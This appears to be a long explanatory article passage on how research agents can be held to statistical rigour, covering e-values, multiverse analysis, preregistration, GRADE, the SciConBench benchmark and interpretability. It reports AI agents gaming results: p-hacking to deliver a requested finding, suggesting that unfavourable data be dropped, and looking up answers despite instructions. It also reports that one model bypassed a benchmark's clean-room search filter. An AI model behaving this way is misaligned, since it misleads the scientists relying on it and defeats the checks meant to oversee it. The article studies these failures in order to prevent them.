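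However, a check justifies only what it covers. More simulated events at 10 metres would have confirmed that the three agents could separate muons from electrons, but would not have shown that their explanation was false. Eulig accepts that checking results is enough when people will use a method only under the conditions in which they tested it. Scientific claims usually extend beyond those conditions, and scientists need an explanation to know how far.

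Checks also take time and money, so a laboratory will test only some of an agent's claims. The untested claims rest only on the agent's evidence and reasoning, unless a record of past success is enough to justify them, as reliabilists hold. The person who chooses what to test often starts from the agent's report. The chemist would have had no particular reason to test the claim about the ester first after reading only the final answer, without the comparison of six hydrogens with three.

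## How can rules for testing hypotheses be built into a research agent?

Many scientists call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true, a valid test still gives a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time. An agent that tests 100 independent hypotheses, all with a true null, will get five false positives on average and has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one.

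The same problem arises when an agent analyses one question in many ways. To test whether protein Q is linked to heart failure, it could choose among four definitions of a "high" level, five sets of factors to adjust for and three rules for excluding people, which gives 60 possible analyses. Because these analyses share data, the chance of a false positive is lower than for 60 independent tests, but it's still well above 5% if the agent reports only the best result.

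In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked an agent running GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding", and it reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials. On simulated data without real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The agents' individual analyses were mostly sound. The researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on fresh data without an effect, and only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The false positives came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't help, because the data had also influenced which analyses they tried.

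Agents with less freedom may do less harm. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents were told to select the defensible result that best matched a given hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, although one agent became more likely to declare the hypothesis supported. Users can also push an agent towards a false positive. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that when staff hoped for a positive result, a company's agent sometimes suggested dropping days with unfavourable results.

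Reviewing the finished report is a weak safeguard, which is a good reason to apply the rules while the agent is working. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), many reports from agents that had searched selectively still passed a review of their methods.

### An error budget

The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5% across 100 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0005. But such a strict threshold misses many real effects. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported discoveries that are false.

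Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true. Testing each at the 5% level identified 64% of the true hypotheses, or about 128. It also produced about 90 false positives from the other 1,800, so 41% of the discoveries were false.

Sargsyan's system instead uses a method called LORD, which sets an allowance for error. Each test uses part of the allowance and each discovery adds to it, so the p-value threshold becomes stricter during a long run of tests without a discovery. LORD sets each threshold using only the results so far, which suits an agent that thinks of its next hypothesis after seeing the last result. The software itself compares each p-value with the threshold, so the agent cannot test a hypothesis without using some of the allowance. In the simulation, the false discovery rate fell to 1.1%,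 but the system found only 29% of the real effects.

An error budget does not help if the p-values are wrong. Sargsyan tried five changes to a program that classifies wines. A flawed test, which counted overlapping pieces of the same data as independent, gave three of the changes p-values below 0.0001, low enough to pass even LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave no p-value below 0.125. The system therefore runs the statistical test in its own code and gives the agent's code only the exploration data. Sargsyan also built a stronger barrier that removes the test data from the agent's environment, but the released system does not yet use it.

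### POPPER and e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests a single hypothesis in several ways. One agent derives a measurable implication of the hypothesis and designs a test. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value. The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses, but it tries to refute the null hypothesis instead. A test that finds nothing weakens the evidence for the scientist's hypothesis, though POPPER never declares that hypothesis false.

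POPPER combines the tests by turning each p-value into an e-value and multiplying the e-values together. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most £1, so the chance of a payout of £20 or more is at most 5%. A higher chance would by itself push the average above £1. Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout from one test on the next.

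POPPER can stop testing at any time, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the results so far. If there is no real effect, its evidence score averages at most 1 whenever it stops, just as nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. The chance that it stops with a score of 20 or more is therefore at most 5%. An agent that instead kept running new tests until one p-value fell below 0.05 would eventually get one, even with no real effect.

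One formula for the conversion is:

**e = 0.5 / √p**

When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value from an exact test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of this formula over that range is exactly 1. Suppose POPPER runs three tests on protein Q:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 28 |

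The product passes 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The conversion is conservative, because a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20, and any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product.

In one run, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence score from 1 to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70 was active in the same tissues as genes related to interleukin-2 (p = 0.0088), which raised the score to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), and the reported final score was 30.78. That score fits only if the third test was counted as a p-value of 1. Leaving the test out would give about 61. Both scores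 pass the threshold of 10 that Huang and colleagues used for a 10% error rate.

POPPER was tested on published findings from six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. False positives were measured on data shuffled so that no real relationships remained. Power was measured as the share of true hypotheses that the system accepted.

| | Published findings | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
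|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positives with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER's false positive rate was close to or below the 10% target. On a small sample of the interleukin-2 tasks, nine biologists and statisticians had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long.

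The guarantee depends on assumptions that the agent can break. One is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is also true. The second ZAP70 test probably fails this because tissues with many immune cells will show high activity of both ZAP70 and the genes related to interleukin-2, even if neither affects the other. The relevance check is meant to catch such tests, but it passed 85% of a sample of proposals, compared with 77% for human raters. Shuffling the data would remove this kind of misleading correlation, so the error rate on real data may be higher than the one in the table.

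The method also assumes that each e-value averages at most 1 given everything the agents have already seen, although the e-values don't have to be independent. Two analyses of the same patients can violate this assumption by counting one chance pattern twice. POPPER's design agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables, so it can't choose a test because the data look promising. But many of the databases are public, and the model may have learned from published papers which tests will succeed.

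The agent that runs the code sees the data, so it could try several tests and report the lowest p-value. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this in 128 failed runs, most of which probably used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Misinterpreting p-values was the most common fault, at 36%. An agent can also make an honest mistake in choosing a test. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in its data but still used a linear regression, which the outliers made unreliable, and so reported a false discovery.

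POPPER also controls the error rate only for each hypothesis separately. If a laboratory gave it 1,000 false hypotheses at the 10% level, it could accept about 100 of them. Huang and colleagues suggest using a Bonferroni correction or a method for controlling false discoveries with e-values, but have not tested either with POPPER. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, object that the system has only analysed existing data. They want agents to design new experiments that could prove a claim wrong, since reanalysing the same data often can't show which explanation is right.

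### Running every defensible analysis

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported almost no change (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to, because the first agent's estimate falls within the second's margin of error, which runs from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.06 per 10 units. Still, someone who read only one of the reports would get a false impression of how settled the question is.

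A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible variants of an analysis and shows how the result depends on each choice. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system for brain imaging with this method built in. The field needs the method because when seventy human teams analysed one imaging dataset, no two used the same procedure and their conclusions differed substantially.

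The researcher first specifies the question, the allowed analyses, the required checks and how far the claim may extend. The system can store these on a "commitment card" with a hash, a code calculated from the card's contents that reveals any later change. Brain Researcher then applies statistical rules. For example, rescaling data before separating the training and test sets leaks information between them, so a rule blocks the result until the agent fixes the error. Xcientist's validation contracts also set conditions in advance, but mainly for the files and results that each stage must produce.

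After the analysis, a "claim card" records one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The claim holds in most admissible analyses, no single defensible choice reverses it, and it passes every required check |
| Qualified | It holds only under conditions that the card names |
| Revised | It failed a check, and a redesigned version passed the same rules |
| Blocked | A problem such as a small sample prevents confirmation, whatever the result |
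| Rejected | It fails the relevant statistical or replication test |
| Deferred | It passes an internal check but must wait for something further, such as outside replication |

These verdicts depend on the analyses in one project, and do not grade the whole body of evidence on a question.

In a study of 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without, the system ran 480 analyses. One hypothesis was that the illness affects connections between major brain systems more than connections within them. Of the 24 distinct analyses relevant to this hypothesis, 12 supported it. All 12 used one of two ordinary measures of correlation, while the 12 that did not support it used one of two other measures. The verdict was "qualified", which is more informative than reporting that half the analyses agreed.

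The automated review in this study also missed an error. After a technical fault, a general coding agent took over and counted every significant difference as support for the hypothesis, even when it was in the wrong direction, so support looked almost universal. A person found the error by reading the code and outputs, and the developers added a rule to catch it in future. They later tested the rules on 16 invalid cases they had assembled themselves, and the system accepted none. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 19%.

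Chen and colleagues also tested seven language models with and without Brain Researcher. Its rules improved the models' choice of tools much more than their citations. The share of tasks in which a model's first choice of tool was correct rose from 23.3% to 93.6%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the system includes a catalogue of tools and one of its developers' co-authors helped define the correct answers. The share of claims with evidence that judges could find and considered supportive rose only from 4.6% to 22.0%. In most of the failures examined, the model cited a real source that was off topic.

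A multiverse also covers only the variants that someone thought to include. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) recounts a study by Bertran and colleagues in which about a third of the choices made by AI analysts were missing from a fixed list, and one of the missing choices changed the conclusion. Whoever writes the list can also bias it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a system meant to reduce this risk, which lists the possible analyses of a published paper and screens them for validity before calculating any results.

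### Committing to a plan first

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the data, the analysis and the standard for success before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which concerns experiments on agents rather than by them, argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from trying again until something works. The paper is responding to some researchers' doubts that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

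*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a direct test in which eleven language models each analysed 240 simulated experiments with no real effect and could revise their analysis over ten rounds. When the models worked on the complete data, 9.6% to 12.5% of their results were false positives, depending on the model. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. The timing made the difference, since the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1% when the researchers applied these same analyses to the complete data and picked the most significant result.

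An agent might still depart from its plan or misread the outcome. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human teams had already tried to replicate each claim with new data, and 20 of the replications had met the criteria for success. An agent has to extract the details of the original study, search for new data and write a 30-item preregistration. It then runs the analysis, compares what it did with its plan, and decides whether the claim replicated. The researchers supply the new data for these later stages so that a failed search does not ruin them.

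GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims (77%), o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5-mini on 19. An agent that always answered "replicated" would have got 20 right, so GPT-5 must have correctly classified at least 10 of the 19 claims that did not replicate. Finding data was much harder than running code. No model found all the required sources for more than 3 of 19 studies, whereas GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95% for execution. All four models are now old, so current ones may do better.

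ReplicatorBench gives less information about whether agents keep to their plans. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, says the project evaluates this, and Nguyen and colleagues name departures from the plan as one cause of wrong conclusions, but their main results don't score it separately. The agent also checks its own compliance, and it can edit every file in its workspace, including the preregistration. A hash of the preregistration, stored where the agent can't change it, would make such edits detectable.

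### Correcting for the search afterwards

A complete plan also removes much of the freedom that makes agents useful for exploring data. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore propose letting the agent search freely and measuring the effect afterwards. They reset the agent and run it again on many random samples, each containing a tenth of the data. They then compare how often it chooses the same analysis in two groups of samples: those in which that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one, and the rest. With u as the reported p-value, and a and b as the rates at which the agent repeats its choice in the two groups:

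**corrected p-value = ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)**

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups of samples, the p-value stays the same. Suppose instead that the agent reported a p-value of 0.01 and repeats its choice in 10% of the favourable samples but only 0.3% of the others. These rates are close to the averages in the simulated trials. The corrected p-value is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00297), or about 0.25, so the finding is no longer significant.

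With up to 640 reruns per analysis, this correction cut the false positive rate in the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1%. It also missed more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the fixed test. In 19 of the 99 trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a correction. The method also assumes that the agent selects analyses in much the same way on small samples as on the full data. It cannot correct for a person who reads the results and asks the agent to try something else, because the researchers cannot reset that person and repeat the decision.

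## Can an AI system weigh a whole body of evidence?

Corrections such as e-values limit false positives within one project, but an agent judging whether protein Q causes heart failure also has to consider what other research groups have found. An agent that looks for one supporting paper on a much-studied question will often find one even if the claim is false, because when many teams test a harmless protein, some are likely to get a false positive.

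Medical researchers deal with this problem by writing systematic reviews, in which they gather all the studies they can find on a question and judge them together. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, rates the certainty of the evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). GRADE has four levels, each with recommended wording. At high certainty, reviewers would write that protein Q "raises" the risk of heart failure. At moderate certainty they would write "probably raises", at low certainty "may raise", and at very low certainty that the evidence is "very uncertain".

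### How GRADE works

Reviewers grade each outcome separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment, normally starts at low, because the groups may differ in other ways. Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws, such as many participants dropping out.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
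- **Indirectness.** The people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision.** The range of plausible results is too wide to settle the question.
- **Publication bias.** Researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise the grade, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large (usually at least a doubling or halving of the risk), if a higher dose has a larger effect, or if the likely remaining biases would make the effect look smaller than it is.

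Suppose the evidence on protein Q consists of the genetic study that the agent cited, the two larger genetic studies that it left out, and its own analysis of 6,000 adults. That analysis gave a hazard ratio of 1.40, with a plausible range from 0.95 to 2.06. A reviewer could grade the claim like this:

1. All the studies are observational, so the grade starts at low.
2. The reviewer finds no serious flaws in how the researchers ran them, so risk of bias changes nothing.
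3. One genetic study found an effect and two larger ones did not. This inconsistency lowers the grade to very low.
4. The studies measured the right protein and the right disease, so there is no problem of indirectness. There would be if the claim were about a drug that lowers protein Q.
5. The agent's estimate is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the risk. This imprecision would cost another level, but the grade is already at the bottom.
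6. Nothing suggests that researchers have hidden other results.
7. A hazard ratio of 1.40 is too small to raise the grade.

The evidence is therefore very uncertain. But a second reviewer could reasonably reach a different grade. This reviewer relies on the genetic studies, because parents pass on gene variants more or less at random, and starts them at high. Newer GRADE guidance allows this if reviewers examine the risk of bias in detail. The reviewer takes off one level because the variants might affect the heart in some other way, and another for the inconsistency. That leaves a grade of low, for which "may raise" is the right wording. The agent's "raise" is too strong under either grading.

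### Can models do the rating?

Most tests of models have covered one part of this process, judging the risk of bias in individual trials. Cochrane's tool, RoB 2, has reviewers judge five aspects of a trial, such as how it randomised people and whether outcome data are missing, and then give an overall rating. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared language models' ratings with those in published Cochrane reviews. The overall ratings matched 57.5% of the time when the question was the effect of being assigned a treatment, and 70% when it was the effect of following it. The models' overall ratings matched those of a separate group of human reviewers 65% and 70% of the time, respectively. The models did worst at judging whether departures from the planned treatment had biased the result.

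*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with human reviewers on the overall rating more often than some pairs of people agreed with each other in earlier studies, but clearly less often than the most consistent pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on an easier task, checking whether rheumatology papers report everything on a standard list. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers about standard formatting, but less often about complex points of method.

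Grading the strength of evidence behind a claim may be harder still. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on medical claims whose evidence had been graded on a four-level scale. When asked for a grade, the models did no better than chance. Yet a simple statistical method could partly recover the grades from the models' internal activations, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models carried some information about the strength of the evidence that they did not use in their answers. Some of that information may have come from the wording of the claims, because the grades were also partly recoverable from the text. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest current systems.

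### SciConBench

An agent that weighs evidence for a user must also find the studies and combine them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes SciConBench, a Princeton-led test of the whole task. It turns each Cochrane review's stated objective into a question and uses the review's conclusions as the reference answer. It had 9,214 questions by October 2026 and gains more every month.

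Cochrane's conclusions are on the web, so an agent could look them up. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues built a "clean room", a layer of software between the agent and its search tools. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's site, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. It also blocks any web page that contains "Cochrane" or the review's title. DeepSeek V4 Pro bypassed it once by recalling a review's catalogue number and requesting the article from another database. The researchers then blocked that route.

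To score an answer, language models split it and the reference into atomic facts, each containing a single piece of information. An LLM judge then decides whether the Cochrane review supports each fact in the answer, contradicts it, or does neither:

**precision = (supported facts / all facts) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts)**

Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose an answer about protein Q contains ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one. Its precision is the share supported (0.6) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.54. If it covers four of the eight facts in the reviewers' conclusions, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.52.

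Jung and colleagues tested eight systems on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. These are the F1 scores of six of them:

| System | No search tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
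| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

All eight systems did worse in the clean room, and the best one lost a third of its score. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance on the open web came from finding the published conclusion, which some agents did even when told not to. The scores without tools, in the first column, support this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from searching the open web and lost nearly all of that gain in the clean room. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with no tools than with clean-room search. Access to the underlying studies seems to have added little or nothing for these three models.

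The drop only roughly measures how much the agents had copied. The clean room also removes some legitimate evidence, since many independent reviews mention Cochrane's methods, and this makes the drop larger. But news stories and earlier editions of a review can get through, so some clean-room answers may still draw on a ready-made conclusion.

Agents sometimes answered badly even when they found the conclusion. In 18 of the 20 records that the researchers read, the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence. Some agents retrieved the Cochrane review and still claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain". In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro said that "high-quality evidence" showed the DASH diet prevents heart disease, but the Cochrane review had found the effect on major outcomes inconclusive and graded the certainty low to very low.

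A low F1 doesn't mean that most of an answer is false. In the clean room, the review supported 45.0% of the facts from o3-deep-research, contradicted 6.3%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 48.7%, some of which may be true. But 73% of o3-deep-research's answers contained at least one contradicted fact. There is no human score for comparison. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as answers, but a second team working independently would probably score lower.

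Newer models do somewhat better. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room on 185 more recent reviews, while six other new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Jung and colleagues report no open-web scores for these seven models, so it isn't clear how much they would gain from finding the answer online.

### Separating statements from facts

Another approach is to design the model itself to weigh evidence. An ordinary language model is trained to predict all text in the same way, whether it comes from a careful trial report or an advertisement. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop an alternative called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the original proposal, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,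 2026) gives a more formal version. Scientist AI is mainly meant to be a safe AI with no goals of its own, but its design also deals directly with evidence.

Before training, software would sort every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a "communication act", a record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. The genetic study would enter the data as "This paper stated in 2024 that protein Q raises the risk of heart failure". Whether protein Q does raise the risk would be a latent variable, something the system has to infer because nobody observes it directly. A component called the Predictor would use all the records to estimate the probability that it does.

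An invented calculation with Bayes' rule shows why the separation matters. Suppose protein Q initially has a 20% chance of being a cause. A favourable paper is four times as likely to appear if protein Q is a cause as if it isn't, so the first paper raises the probability to 50%. Two larger studies then find no effect, and each of those results is four times as likely if protein Q is not a cause. If the three studies are independent, the probability falls to about 6%. A system that had stored the first paper's conclusion as a fact could not make this correction. The formal model also has variables for which records end up in the data, so in principle it could allow for unpublished studies.

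The Predictor could answer a question directly or by way of possible explanations that a second component, the Explainer, suggests. The two answers should agree. In an example from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close. The paper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance should be:

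**0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307**

Potash tested whether seven existing language models, none of them trained this way, give consistent answers to such questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the totals of its separate answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. The models did well on simple calculations but had more trouble when a claim had several parts and the descriptions were verbal, such as "most sources are careful". These harder cases are closer to a real scientific literature. Inconsistent answers also tended to be less accurate, so a laboratory could use this check to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones, although consistent answers can also be wrong.

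These results show that some current models can do part of what Scientist AI requires, but they do not test Scientist AI itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting software must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. Their safety results are mathematical and depend on assumptions about training. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no trained Predictor. It is therefore unknown whether a trained Predictor would weigh scientific evidence better than an ordinary language model.

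### When experts disagree

One objection to building in rules like GRADE is that they depend on judgements about which experts disagree. The RoB 2 study provides indirect evidence of this. On whether a trial had reported its results selectively, the models agreed with the separate reviewers 93.8% of the time but with Cochrane only 73.8%. If both comparisons cover the same judgements, the reviewers and Cochrane must have disagreed on at least 20% of them. Two doctors disagreed even on a simpler task for SciConBench, which was to judge whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or did not address individual facts. They agreed on only 69%, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed on 83% of judgements about whether an answer covered a fact from the reviewers' conclusions, with a kappa of 0.66.

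A model that matches human ratings 65% of the time is therefore not necessarily wrong the other 35% of the time. But even if a model agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, it may not be a safe replacement for them. Different review teams make different mistakes, while one widely used model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of reviews.

More specific rules may reduce the disagreement. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared two models with human raters on four quality checklists, using an index on which lower numbers mean closer agreement. The index was 0.167 and 0.252 for two checklists with well-defined criteria, against an average of 0.422 for all four. The index measures agreement between models and people, so it is only suggestive evidence about agreement among people. Specific rules can also produce ratings that agree but share the same error.

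Scientist AI would not avoid these judgements, because its designers have to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Scientists accept that statement because they have weighed a large body of evidence, not because they measured it directly or proved it mathematically. The Predictor is supposed to do that weighing.

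GRADE at least makes the disagreement visible. The two reviewers of protein Q differ mainly over whether to treat inherited gene variants as a kind of random assignment, and a reader who knows this can choose between their grades. The reader can't do that if an agent reports only "low certainty". The agent should also report the starting level, each change to it and the studies behind that change, so that an expert who rejects one step can recalculate the grade without it.

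## What grounds can a predictive model give when it cites nothing?

A predictive model, such as the one that put a patient's chance of heart failure at 0.23, gives only its answer, without the steps that reviewers can show for a GRADE rating. But researchers can study the model itself by looking for the parts of the input that the prediction depends on, searching the network's internal calculations for meaningful patterns, or replacing the network with a formula that people can read.

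These methods all produce a statement about the model, such as "this prediction depends on protein Q". Researchers can check that statement in different ways, and each supports a different conclusion. Agreement with known biology makes the statement more believable. Intervening on the model shows whether the model uses what the statement describes. Only measurements of cells, animals or people can show whether nature works the same way.

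### Parts of the input

Attribution means estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. For the heart failure model, a researcher could replace the patient's protein Q level with the average level and run the model again. If the predicted chance falls from 0.23 to 0.15, the high level of protein Q accounts for 0.08 of the prediction.

For a molecule, the parts are atoms and the bonds between them. Nature's *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises a study in which Wong and colleagues used attribution to look for new drugs:

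1. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which ones stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which ones harmed human cells.
2. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and then predicted both properties for 12,076,365 compounds.
3. They took compounds that the networks predicted would be active against the bacterium and safe for human cells. An algorithm removed atoms and bonds from each one, looking for a small piece that the networks still predicted would be active. Wong and colleagues call such a piece a rationale.
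4. They grouped compounds that shared a rationale into possible classes of antibiotic, and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory.

Active compounds were more common in the classes that came from rationales. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* and reduced skin and thigh infections in mice.

Removing atoms is an intervention on the model, and it shows which part of a molecule the networks respond to. The laboratory tests would be good evidence that a compound kills bacteria even if its rationale were wrong. A chemist can test the rationale too, by altering the part of the molecule it identifies and checking whether the compound still works. Rationales also help chemists choose what to test, because they can see whether a candidate resembles a known class, such as the penicillins, that many bacteria already resist.

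Some scores, such as attention weights, look like attributions but are weaker evidence. Many protein models calculate these weights, which determine how much one amino acid affects the processing of another. *From conservation scores to language models* describes an analysis in which up to 63% of the strongest weights linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review cautions that this doesn't prove the model relies on the protein's structure for its predictions. Testing that would require changing the weights and seeing whether the predictions changed.

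### Features inside the network

A network may combine many parts of its input into a more abstract concept, such as "binding site", which attribution to single amino acids won't reveal. Individual neurons don't help much either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, a phenomenon researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the patterns. It takes x, the list of activations in one layer of the original model, and approximates it as a sum of features:

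**x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ**

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active for the current input, and b is a constant list. Training chooses these values to minimise a loss:

**loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)**

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input. The number λ sets the balance between them.

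Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a common pattern gives them activations of 3 and 4. Two features that each copy one neuron would need strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single feature with d = (0.6, 0.8) would need a strength of 5. Both options reproduce the activations exactly, but the single feature has a lower total strength, so training favours it and the pattern gets its own unit.

The loss doesn't refer to biology, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) did this for a small version of ESM-2, a model trained to predict missing amino acids in proteins. They expanded the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into 10,240 features, then compared the features with the labels in Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the functional parts of proteins. They counted a feature as a match for a label if its F1 score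 for that label was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons. These counts exaggerate the gap because there are 32 times as many features as neurons; the shares are 25% and 14%. The scoring was also generous, since a feature could get full recall for a long region of a protein by responding to one or two positions in it. Two other results are more convincing. The features covered 143 biological concepts and the neurons only 15. And when Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders, some features still matched single types of amino acid, but none matched the more complex concepts. The original autoencoders must therefore have found those concepts in what ESM-2 had learned.

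Some apparent errors were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short sequence found in certain enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif there. A different feature pointed to possible unlabelled binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but these predictions still need testing.

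Simon and Zou also intervened on ESM-2 by strengthening some of its features. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three of the features respond to this repeat. When they strengthened those three features at one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three places later. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they made the change. The repeat features therefore influence the model's predictions as their description implies, at least in the few short sequences tested.

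Adjusting a model's features can't show what a real protein would do. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that doing so while the model designed enzymes raised the enzymes' predicted activity. A computer made that prediction, so the enzymes may be no better in a test tube.

### How well the labels hold up

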